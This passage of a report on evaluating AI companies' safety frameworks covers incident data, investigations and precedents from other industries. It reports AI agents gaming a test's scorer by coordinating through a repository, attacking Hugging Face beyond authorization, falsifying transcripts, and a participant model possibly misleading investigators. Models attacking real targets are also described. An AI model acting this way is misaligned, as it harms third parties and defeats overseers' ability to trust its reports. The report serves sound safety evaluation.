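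Outsiders can count incidents without relying on what a company discloses. Fortune (2026) reported on traces of OpenAI's agents that had turned up in places such as Vanderbilt University's public web statistics. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for scheming by AI systems in more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the number rose 4.9-fold over that period, according to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. But this count depends on how many people use AI agents and what they choose to post. If use had tripled, incidents per user would have risen only 1.6-fold.

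### Learning from one event

When there are too few incidents to compare rates, an evaluator can still find out why one happened. The Decoder reported that METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. METR's own investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good model.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software repository. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face. To investigate, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI, where they read messages and transcripts and questioned nine of the company's researchers.

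According to the investigators' reconstruction, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the hacking test they were taking was scored. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and the repository let them find one another and work on this together.

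An evaluator can compare each step of such an account with the framework. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its filters against cyberattacks for the test, and METR thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A framework that requires safeguards only before release would therefore not have covered the model, even if the company had followed the framework faithfully.

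METR was also unusually open about the limits of its evidence. OpenAI had chosen roughly the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have missed agents that behaved differently. After METR pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

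Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. Their remit did not include OpenAI's plans to prevent another such attack. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions with the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future in mind. Cotra, one of the three, thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

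#### Running the event again

Investigators can restart an AI model partway through an incident, change one thing and see whether it does the same again, which is impossible after a plane crash. Anthropic did this with its incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

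Reruns can also show how much of the outcome was luck. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but on most reruns it continued. Counting incidents by damage would put this one among the milder ones, but the model's behaviour was more dangerous than the outcome suggests.

Investigators can also test whether a safeguard would have stopped a past incident. Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that the ones in its coding product would have blocked two. This is as close as anyone has come to observing a counterfactual for a single event, but it doesn't show whether the framework led the company to build those classifiers. And because investigators study the events that got through, they learn little about how many others the existing safeguards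 stopped.

### Comparing periods, companies and states

The simplest design compares a company's incident counts before and after it adopts a framework. Its main weakness is that models become more capable and more widely used in the meantime, so incidents may increase even if the framework works. An evaluator can allow for this by also counting incidents over the same period at a second company that has no framework.

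| | Incidents in the year before | Incidents in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Company that adopts a framework | 30 | 24 |
| Company that does not | 20 | 28 |

Incidents at the second company rose by 40%. If incidents at the first company would have risen by the same proportion without the framework, it would have had 42. It had 24, which is 43% fewer. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a reduction of only 20%. But because the numbers are so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 43% estimate runs from a reduction of 74% to an increase of 25%.

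Comparing companies that adopted frameworks at different times would provide more data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs several months apart, so the later adopters could have served as a comparison for the earlier ones. But nobody kept comparable records of incidents at the time, and it is too late to collect them for that period.

An evaluator could instead compare companies that have frameworks with those that don't. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, five have one and four do not. If frameworks made no difference, all five would have lower incident rates than all four only one time in 126 by chance. But the five are American or American-owned, while the four are Chinese or French. Differences in regulation, wealth or customers could produce the same result, and a significance test can't separate their effects from the framework's.

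#### Why companies act when they do

Companies often tighten their policies after something has gone wrong. OpenAI, for example, promised its reporting framework after the wiki incident became public. A company that acts after an exceptionally bad year will probably have a better one next, even if the new policy does nothing, because a year that bad is seldom followed by another. Evaluators should therefore compare several years before the change with several years after it.

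Companies also affect one another. If a rival without a framework copies the first company's safeguards, the difference between them shrinks and the framework seems less effective than it is. Attackers moving from the first company to the rival would have the opposite effect.

One company's incident count can also jump because another company has disclosed an incident. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, referred to that announcement, reported what Anthropic had found in its own transcripts and encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews.

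Frequent revisions make all these comparisons harder. The nine versions of Anthropic's policy have lasted less than four months on average. At 20 incidents a year, that is about six per version, and a fall from six to three between versions has a p-value of 0.51. It would be more realistic to study a single commitment that lasted through several versions, such as a rule that models may not access the internet during tests.

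#### What the state laws make possible

Researchers often evaluate a law by comparing states that pass it at different times, but this method doesn't suit AI safety frameworks because there is no unaffected state to compare. California's law started in January 2026, a year ahead of those in New York and Illinois. However, a frontier model is the same in every state, and a developer that writes a framework for California is unlikely to run its models without one in New York. The New York and Illinois laws also start on the same day, which makes it almost impossible to separate their effects.

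The laws are more useful for studying reporting. According to The Paypers, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. If reports jump in the first weeks of 2027, the cause is unlikely to be a sudden change in the models, and the size of the jump would give some idea of how many incidents companies had left unreported. However, six companies are also due to have outside auditors by then, which would make a jump harder to interpret. An evaluator would also have to merge reports of the same incident made to different states.

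An evaluator could also compare companies just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold with companies just below it, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. But very few developers of frontier models are likely to be close enough to the threshold for this comparison.

### Which harms are common enough to study

These designs can work for harms that happen dozens of times a year and leave a record, such as agents entering systems without permission, leaks of user data, or fraud committed with a company's models. With shared definitions and a few years of steady reporting, researchers could find out whether a safeguard makes such events less common.

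Catastrophes are too rare to count. If each of twelve companies had a 1% chance of causing one in any year, it would take almost 400 years to accumulate the 46 events needed from before the frameworks began, and as long again for those needed afterwards. The evaluator would also have to wait for the events that the frameworks are supposed to prevent.

A fall in near misses is evidence about catastrophes only if the two share causes. Cutting off the internet during tests would have prevented most of the break-ins of 2026, and it may well make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape. But it would not stop a customer from using a released model to help make a weapon.

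Most of the expected harm may also come from events too rare to appear in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models cause 50 small incidents a year, costing $1 million each, and have a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected annual harm is $50 million from the small incidents and $1 billion from the catastrophe. A framework that prevented 90% of the small incidents would look very successful in an outcome evaluation, but it would reduce the expected harm by only about 4%.

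## Using results from similar policies in other industries

AI safety frameworks have existed for three years, but chemical companies, factories and hospitals have worked under written safety policies for decades. Where harms are common enough to count, researchers have compared sites that adopted such policies with sites that didn't. The results give an evaluator a starting estimate of how well an AI company's framework might work, but they can't establish whether it does. They also show how easily a careless comparison produces the wrong answer.

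### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

The closest precedent for a voluntary AI safety framework is Responsible Care, which the main US chemical trade association launched in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and public opinion had turned against the industry. The programme's six codes list more than 100 management practices, but each company sets its own targets. The pollution code, for example, requires "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but sets no minimum reduction. In the early years, the association let members assess their own progress without requiring outside checks, and it expelled nobody for falling short.

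King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members among about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from reports required by US law, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. A simple before-and-after study would still have made the programme look successful, because the industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the industry's good reputation.

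In their main analysis, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. When they controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That estimate relies on the few firms that joined or left, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. They also suggest that it may have drawn public attention to non-members and so spurred them to improve. In that case, the comparison understates how much the programme helped the industry as a whole.

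Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They needed an instrument, which is something that affects whether a company joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the company's other plants. For example, pressure from regulators on a plant in New Jersey may make its owner more likely to join, but it shouldn't directly make the owner's plant in Louisiana cleaner.

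By this method, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Emissions at all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals almost four years of that decline. The method fails if a company applies what it learned in one state to its plants in another. The size of the estimate is also unstable. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no average difference in pollution per employee, though some versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7% to 9%. None of these results suggests that membership reduced pollution.

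*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates, using an instrumental variable, that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching similar plants instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting rate. Both estimates suggest a benefit, though they differ greatly in size.

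So the same code, without outside checks, seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. A plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, an AI company's voluntary framework is more likely to protect its model weights, which the company badly wants to keep, than to stop its customers from harming other people.

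From 2005 the association required every member to obtain independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding an auditor will make a weak code effective.

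### Separating selection from effect in certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. A company earned the certificate by having the required processes and procedures, regardless of its injury rate. A buyer who saw that certified factories had fewer injuries could not tell whether the standard had made them safer or whether factories that were already safer had applied for certification.

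*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. It found that sites that went on to seek certification already had fewer injuries than comparable sites, the opposite of the pattern in Responsible Care. It also compared changes in injuries at certified sites with changes at similar uncertified ones, and estimated that certification reduced all injury and illness cases by 20% and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

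The selection effect may have been large. In a draft of the study, each additional injury case was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting a certified system within two years, according to *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) by Bureau Veritas, a company that sells such certificates.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. If a new manager both applies for the certificate and replaces the dangerous machines, researchers will wrongly credit the certificate with the effect of replacing the machines.

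A Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified systems with 12,297 similar ones that did not. Adopters had 14% fewer severe accidents than the others two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it. The ratio of these relative rates is 0.85 / 0.86, or about 0.99, so the improvement after certification was roughly 1%. A researcher with data only from the later years would have attributed the full 15% difference to certification.

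Part of the early advantage could still be an effect of the standard, because companies may have improved while preparing for the certifier's visit. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from selection. AI frameworks have the same problem, since a company that plans to publish one will probably start tightening its safeguards beforehand. An evaluator who measures from the publication date will miss that part of the effect.

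Another Danish study, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, identified a small group of workplaces with the certificate that had plenty of formal process but little specific preventive work, described there as a possible sign of window dressing.

### Laws that require a company to write its own plan

California's SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company that writes it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) calls this approach management-based regulation, in which firms must evaluate the risks their business creates and plan how to manage them. Fourteen US states passed laws of this kind on toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic substances, but set no limit on emissions.

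Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in those states with plants elsewhere. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that an earlier version of this work found that plants under the laws cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

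Pounds are a crude measure, because a pound of one chemical can do far more damage than a pound of another. Plants also have to report a chemical only if they use or process more than a certain amount of it, so a plant that drops just below the limit looks as though it has eliminated its emissions of that chemical. The states were not a random sample either, and a state where voters care enough about pollution to pass such a law may put pressure on its factories in other ways too.

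Still, this is the most encouraging result for laws like SB 53, so it matters why the plans worked. Coglianese and Nash suggest that many factories had ways to both save money and reduce pollution, but nobody had thought them worth looking for. The law forced managers to look, and they had a financial reason to adopt any measure that paid for itself. Planning is much less likely to get companies to adopt measures that cost a lot and don't benefit them. Experts at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarize thought the biggest environmental gains needed large investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead companies to make either change.

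They also describe a voluntary programme for metal finishers whose baseline made it look more effective than it was. More than 300 firms joined and could show that they polluted less than in 1992, but the programme only started in 1998, and many of the improvements had come before then.

### Random inspections

The timing of workplace safety inspections usually makes their effect on injuries hard to measure. Levine (2012) told the US Congress that inspectors often come because of a serious accident, and that injury rates tend to fall after a bad spell even without an inspection. Researchers could avoid this problem in California, where the state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006.

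*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and their cost fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

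Levine called this a randomized controlled trial, the most convincing type of evaluation, but the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence only "moderate". The inspection agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which list it had drawn them from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. That group may have included firms that the agency had picked but inspectors never visited. This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because the two groups had similar injury rates and trends beforehand.

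The 9.4% effect is smaller than the 20% estimated for certification but easier to believe, because the firms didn't choose to take part. A wider review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, likewise found that enforcement works more consistently than other approaches but has smaller effects.

### The surgical safety checklist

The surgical safety checklist has a longer and more confusing record than any of these policies. The World Health Organization designed it as 19 items for the surgical team to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for example, the patient's identity, the part of the body being operated on, and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

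*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested the World Health Organization's checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) examined what happened when hospitals across the province adopted surgical checklists. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reported a trial that introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order at two Norwegian hospitals.

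| Study | Operations without and with the checklist | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues, two hospitals | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The first study suggested that the checklist could almost halve deaths from surgery, and hospitals around the world adopted it. The far larger Ontario study found no significant change in deaths or complications. It estimated a 9% reduction in the odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This rules out anything close to a halving, but it is compatible with a reduction of 10% or 15%, which would still save many lives.

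#### Did the teams use it?

Hospitals in Ontario had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it nearly always. But a nurse can tick all 19 boxes without anyone else in the room listening. Many Ontario hospitals used the checklist because they were required to, whereas the hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had local teams to introduce it.

*Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality* (van Klei et al., 2012) compared deaths at a Dutch hospital before and after it introduced the checklist. Where staff had completed the checklist, the odds of death were less than half what they had been before. Where staff had completed only part of it or none, the odds had not fallen. This difference may overstate the benefit of completing the checklist, because teams are less likely to finish a form when a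 patient is bleeding to death, so sicker patients may have ended up in the group without a completed checklist.

#### Was something else improving?

The first study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from the effects of any other changes at those hospitals, including any extra care staff took because they knew researchers were watching.

The figures give some reason to suspect this. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Suppose that these measures were the only cause of the improvement, and that they worked so well that no patient who received all six ever died. All the deaths before the checklist would then have been among the other 65.8% of patients, at a rate of 1.5 / 0.658, or 2.28%. Afterwards that group had shrunk to 43.3% of patients, so overall mortality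 would have been

0.433 × 2.28% = 0.99%

The actual figure was 0.8%, lower than even perfect measures could have achieved. This calculation ignores any patients who received five of the measures instead of two, and chance may have played a part. Better teamwork could also have saved lives in ways that the six measures didn't capture, but so could changes unrelated to the checklist.

Surgery also tends to become safer over time, which makes a checklist look more effective in any before-and-after study. The Ontario study limited this bias by comparing only the three months before adoption with three months after, but that may have been too short for teams to learn to use the checklist well. The study also relied on routine hospital records, which probably miss many complications, as their low complication rates suggest.

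The hospitals' starting death rates matter too. In the richer half of the original eight hospitals, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that was not statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals already had a death rate of 0.71%, so a checklist had fewer deaths to prevent.

#### The later evidence

The Norwegian trial best accounts for trends unrelated to the checklist, because it compared specialties that had the checklist with those still waiting for it. Complications fell by 42%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Staff also knew when they were using the checklist.

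Results from larger groups of hospitals are also more favourable than Ontario's. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped them introduce the checklist. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) found that deaths after surgery at these hospitals fell by 22% relative to the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme are probably better run than those that don't. In Scotland, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) reported that deaths among surgical patients fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, with no similar change among other patients. Scotland was running a broader patient safety programme at the same time, so the checklist may account for only part of the fall.

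The checklist probably reduces harm when it prompts team members to talk to one another, though by less than the first study suggested. A government can require hospitals to complete a form much more easily than it can require that conversation. For an AI framework, the equivalent of completing the form without the conversation is a risk assessment that staff write after management has settled the release date. Such an assessment would pass most of the adherence checks an auditor could make.

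### Does reading a code change decisions?

A framework also has to influence the engineers and managers who make decisions under it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the main professional society for computing. In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios that involved an ethical choice, and only some of them saw the code first. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to their decisions.

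Participants had read the code only once and were answering questions about imaginary cases, with no colleagues, deadlines or consequences. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a policy that a company trains its staff to follow and enforces with a veto over releases. It is better evidence against the belief that publishing a set of principles will by itself improve what engineers do.

### Deciding how far a result carries over

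People who write about AI policy often borrow ideas from older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, and finds that this work is quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven approaches. With so many industries to choose from, people can easily find a precedent that supports what they already believe. An evaluator should therefore choose a precedent based on how closely it resembles the framework, before looking up how well it worked.

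The next step is to compare the two cases on five points and note whether each difference would make the policy work better or worse in AI.

- **Mechanism.** By what steps did the policy reduce harm, and could the same steps happen at an AI company?
- **Enforcement.** Who checks, and what does a company lose if it breaks its promises?
- **Speed of feedback.** How soon does anyone learn that a measure has failed?
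- **Size of the worst harm.** Did the study count the kind of harm that matters here, or only smaller and more frequent ones?
- **Pace of change.** Will the policy still fit the technology by the time anyone has evaluated it?

Enforcement may explain the best-known success of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but they point out that a government regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In a later article from the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes generally combine an outside threat with impartial checks. Frontier AI developers are few, as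 nuclear operators were, which should make it easier for them to monitor one another. But regulation shielded the nuclear operators from much of the competition that AI companies face.

#### One voluntary framework and one required by law

Anthropic's policy in 2024, before any state required one, is a good comparison for Responsible Care. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is closer to the plans that states required for toxic chemicals.

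| | Anthropic's policy in 2024, compared with Responsible Care | OpenAI's framework under SB 53, compared with the toxic chemical laws |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Similar: reputation, and targets the company sets itself | Partly similar: planning may reveal cheap safeguards, but some safeguards are expensive |
| Enforcement | Similar: no outside penalty, though the text was public | Similar in form: a legal duty to plan, with the content left to the company |
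| Speed of feedback | Slower: no yearly figures for harm that the law requires | Slower for misuse, faster for accidents during testing |
| Worst harm | Much larger than routine pollution | Much larger than routine pollution |
| Pace of change | Much faster | Much faster |

Most of these differences make the voluntary framework less likely to succeed than the chemical industry's programme. Chemical companies had to publish their emissions every year, so outsiders could see which ones were failing, yet members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. Anthropic did not have to publish comparable figures, and it could rewrite its policy without anyone's approval. One advantage of its framework was that the public could read its promises, while Responsible Care members sent their self-assessments to a trade association.

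The kind of company that adopts the policy probably also differs. The dirtier chemical firms joined Responsible Care, whereas the first AI company to publish a framework is the one safety graders rank highest. A comparison of AI companies with and without frameworks is therefore more likely to resemble the one for OHSAS 18001 and to overstate the frameworks' effect, because the companies that write them may already be safer.

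A law that requires a safety framework makes a company plan, which can lead it to adopt cheap measures it might have overlooked, such as blocking internet access during tests. OpenAI's monitoring is expensive, and pausing a training run costs even more. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation may be too small to make a company take such measures, since it is less than one day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The evidence from toxic chemicals therefore supports the cheap measures in a framework much better than the expensive ones.

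The last step is to turn the comparison into a number. The evaluator estimates the probability that the result carries over, and keeps the original opinion for the case in which it doesn't:

new probability = carry-over × probability given the precedent + (1 − carry-over) × prior probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator initially gives the voluntary framework and the framework under SB 53 each a 50% chance of working. Based on the pollution studies, the evaluator estimates a 20% chance that a code like Responsible Care works, and a 50% chance that this estimate applies to AI. If it doesn't apply, the evaluator keeps the initial 50%. The voluntary framework's probability of working is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 35%. If the evaluator estimates from the state laws that required plans have an 80% chance of working, and that this estimate has a 40% chance of applying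 to AI, the probability for the framework under SB 53 is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62%.

Evaluators who use GRADE mark evidence down for the same reason, which they call indirectness. The markdown should be largest for catastrophes, because we can learn very little about the next disaster like Bhopal from studies of routine emissions and workplace injuries. An evaluator who cares only about harm on that scale might set the carry-over at 0.1. They would then give the framework under SB 53 a 53% chance of working, only slightly above the 50% they started with.

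An evaluator has to judge the carry-over, but can improve that judgment with evidence from inside the company. If OpenAI's records showed that writing the framework had led staff to a safeguard they hadn't considered before, the planning mechanism would have worked at least once in AI, and 0.4 would be too low.

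## Grading the whole body of evidence with GRADE

An evaluator can't just add up test scores, forecasts, audits, attack tests, incident counts and results from other industries, because they answer different questions. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they have laboratory findings, patient records and a few trials on one treatment. Many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how strongly all the evidence together supports a conclusion. Researchers began developing GRADE in 2000. More than 100 organizations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it (Montgomery, Movsisyan and colleagues, 2019, *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews*).

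### How the ratings work

The evaluator first writes a question that names the population, the intervention, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. The evaluator then rates the evidence for one outcome at a time, using all the studies that measured it. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of trials that record both strokes and deaths, and in which everyone knows who received the treatment. Expectations can influence whether a doctor diagnoses a stroke, but hardly whether they record a death. The same trials may therefore provide better evidence about deaths than about strokes.

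| Certainty | How close the true effect is to the estimate |
|---|---|
| High | Very probably close |
| Moderate | Probably close, but possibly quite different |
| Low | Possibly quite different |
| Very low | Probably quite different |

GRADE initially rates evidence from randomized trials as high and evidence from other studies as low. The evaluator then considers five reasons to lower the rating and three to raise it. *Core GRADE 4*, part of a newer series of articles on the method, keeps the same starting ratings.

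| Reason | Change | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down 1 or 2 | Faults in a study's design or conduct that could distort its result |
| Inconsistency | Down 1 or 2 | Results that differ widely for no known reason |
| Indirectness | Down 1 or 2 | Studies of a different population, intervention, comparison or outcome |
| Imprecision | Down 1 or 2 | Too few people or events to pin down the effect |
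| Publication bias | Down 1 or 2 | Signs that unwelcome results are missing |
| Large effect | Up 1 or 2 | A difference too big for the likely biases to explain |
| Dose-response | Up 1 | More of the intervention going with more of the effect |
| Opposing bias | Up 1 | An effect that appears although the likely biases would hide it |

Grading evidence this way takes more judgment than it seems to. An appraiser with slight doubts about bias, inconsistency and imprecision could mark the evidence down once and explain why, while a more lenient one could leave the grade unchanged. Schünemann and colleagues accept that appraisers may disagree, and think the method's great merit is that they have to state their judgments openly.

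### Expert opinion and modelled estimates

Expert opinion has no level of its own in GRADE, because it is an interpretation of evidence. *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman) gives the example of a surgeon who reports having operated on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of the cancer. That report is evidence, but the surgeon's claim that the operation works is an opinion.

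They recommend collecting experts' observations on a structured form and treating them like a series of case reports. For a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare clotting disorder, they asked specialists how many patients they had seen and how much various treatments had helped. They rated the certainty of this evidence very low because of bias and imprecision, but it was better than letting each specialist argue from memory.

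By this standard, the MIT panel's forecast that mitigations would roughly halve the chance of some catastrophes wouldn't count as a finding. A tester's record of attacking eight companies' filters and getting past six would count, and so would an engineer's list of launches that a framework delayed. Both would still have the weaknesses of case reports, since people remember a dramatic delay better than the many launches that went ahead.

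Models need a different rule. Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, in *GRADE Guidelines 30*, count even a single multiplication as a simple model, so the chain from text to harm also counts as one. They propose that the overall certainty of a model's inputs should be no higher than that of the least certain input to which the result is sensitive.

Suppose an evaluator has excellent evidence that a company follows its framework 70% of the time and that its safeguards remove half of the risk they are applied to, but can only guess how much of the risk the framework's text covers. If the true coverage could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the framework removes between 3.5% and 31.5% of the risk. The result depends heavily on the guess, so it gets the same certainty rating as the guess, however strong the evidence for the other two numbers. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast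 cancer mammography screening* used this rule, starting each modelled result at the lowest certainty among the model's main inputs.

The result can fall further if the model itself is wrong. For example, simple multiplication overstates the effect if the company neglects the safeguards that work best. Brozek and colleagues would count that flaw in the model as a risk of bias.

### A worked example

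The question is: "Among frontier AI developers, does following a published safety framework, compared with having none, reduce severe incidents?"

The evaluator also has to decide which claim the certainty rating applies to. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that for complicated public policies, it is often most practical to rate the certainty that the policy has any effect at all. This standard is lenient, since a framework that removed a thousandth of the risk would meet it. If the claim were that the framework removes at least a tenth of the risk, the rating would be the same or lower.

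GRADE users also score each outcome's importance from 1 to 9, where 4 to 6 means important and 7 to 9 means critical. The scores below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Importance | Main evidence | Start | Changes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer commitments | 4 | Published commitments of nine companies | Low | Up 1 for a large effect | Moderate |
| Adherence | 6 | Reviews and admissions, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI | Low | Down for risk of bias | Very low |
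| Safeguard strength | 6 | Benchmark results for eight companies | Low | Down for risk of bias and imprecision | Very low |
| Reported severe incidents | 8 | Companies' own disclosures | Low | Down for risk of bias and publication bias | Very low |
| Catastrophe | 9 | No events, so only surrogates and forecasts | Low | Down for indirectness and imprecision | Very low |

#### Commitments, adherence and safeguards

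The evidence that frameworks lead to clearer commitments gets the best rating. In the AI Safety Index, all five companies with a framework got a better grade for this domain than any of the four without one. The usual rival explanation is that the five would have published equally specific commitments anyway, but that makes little sense here, because those commitments would themselves have been a framework. This justifies rating the evidence up one level for a large effect, but not two, because xAI's grade was only one step above those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

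SaferAI's scores for written frameworks ranged from 8% to 34%, but this range is no reason to mark the evidence down for inconsistency. Montgomery and colleagues point out that if the question is whether there is any effect, results that vary in size but agree in direction are consistent enough.

Evaluators need to reword the question about adherence before they can grade the evidence on it, because a company without a framework has nothing to adhere to. They can instead ask whether companies with a framework are more likely to take the precautions that frameworks typically require, such as monitoring the agents they use internally. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is the best piece of evidence, because the company tied that monitoring to the threshold. But to make a comparison, evaluators need the same information from companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which answered the Future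 of Life Institute's survey. Without that information, the evidence is a set of case reports, which GRADE appraisers usually mark down from low to very low.

FAR.AI's attack tests can't show whether a framework makes safeguards stronger, because all four models came from companies that have one. Stanford's HELM AIR benchmark does allow a comparison. Companies with a framework scored 0.13 higher on average, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.46, so the true difference could favour either group. The groups also differ in wealth and home country.

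The case for marking this outcome up for dose-response is weak, even though companies with higher-scoring frameworks tended to do better in both tests. Upgrades generally apply only to evidence without major faults, according to Montgomery and colleagues, and spending on safety could explain the whole pattern.

The "very low" rating applies to the claim that having a framework leads to stronger safeguards. Evidence from similar tests would rate higher on a narrower question. For example, if researchers randomly assigned attackers to a model with its filter on or off, the evidence that the filter stops attacks would start at "high."

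#### Incidents and catastrophe

The incident counts come from companies that searched their own records and decided what to publish. Schünemann and colleagues list uneven searching among the flaws of observational studies, because looking harder for an outcome in one group than in the other biases the comparison. This bias probably makes frameworks look worse than they are, since companies that monitor their agents find more incidents.

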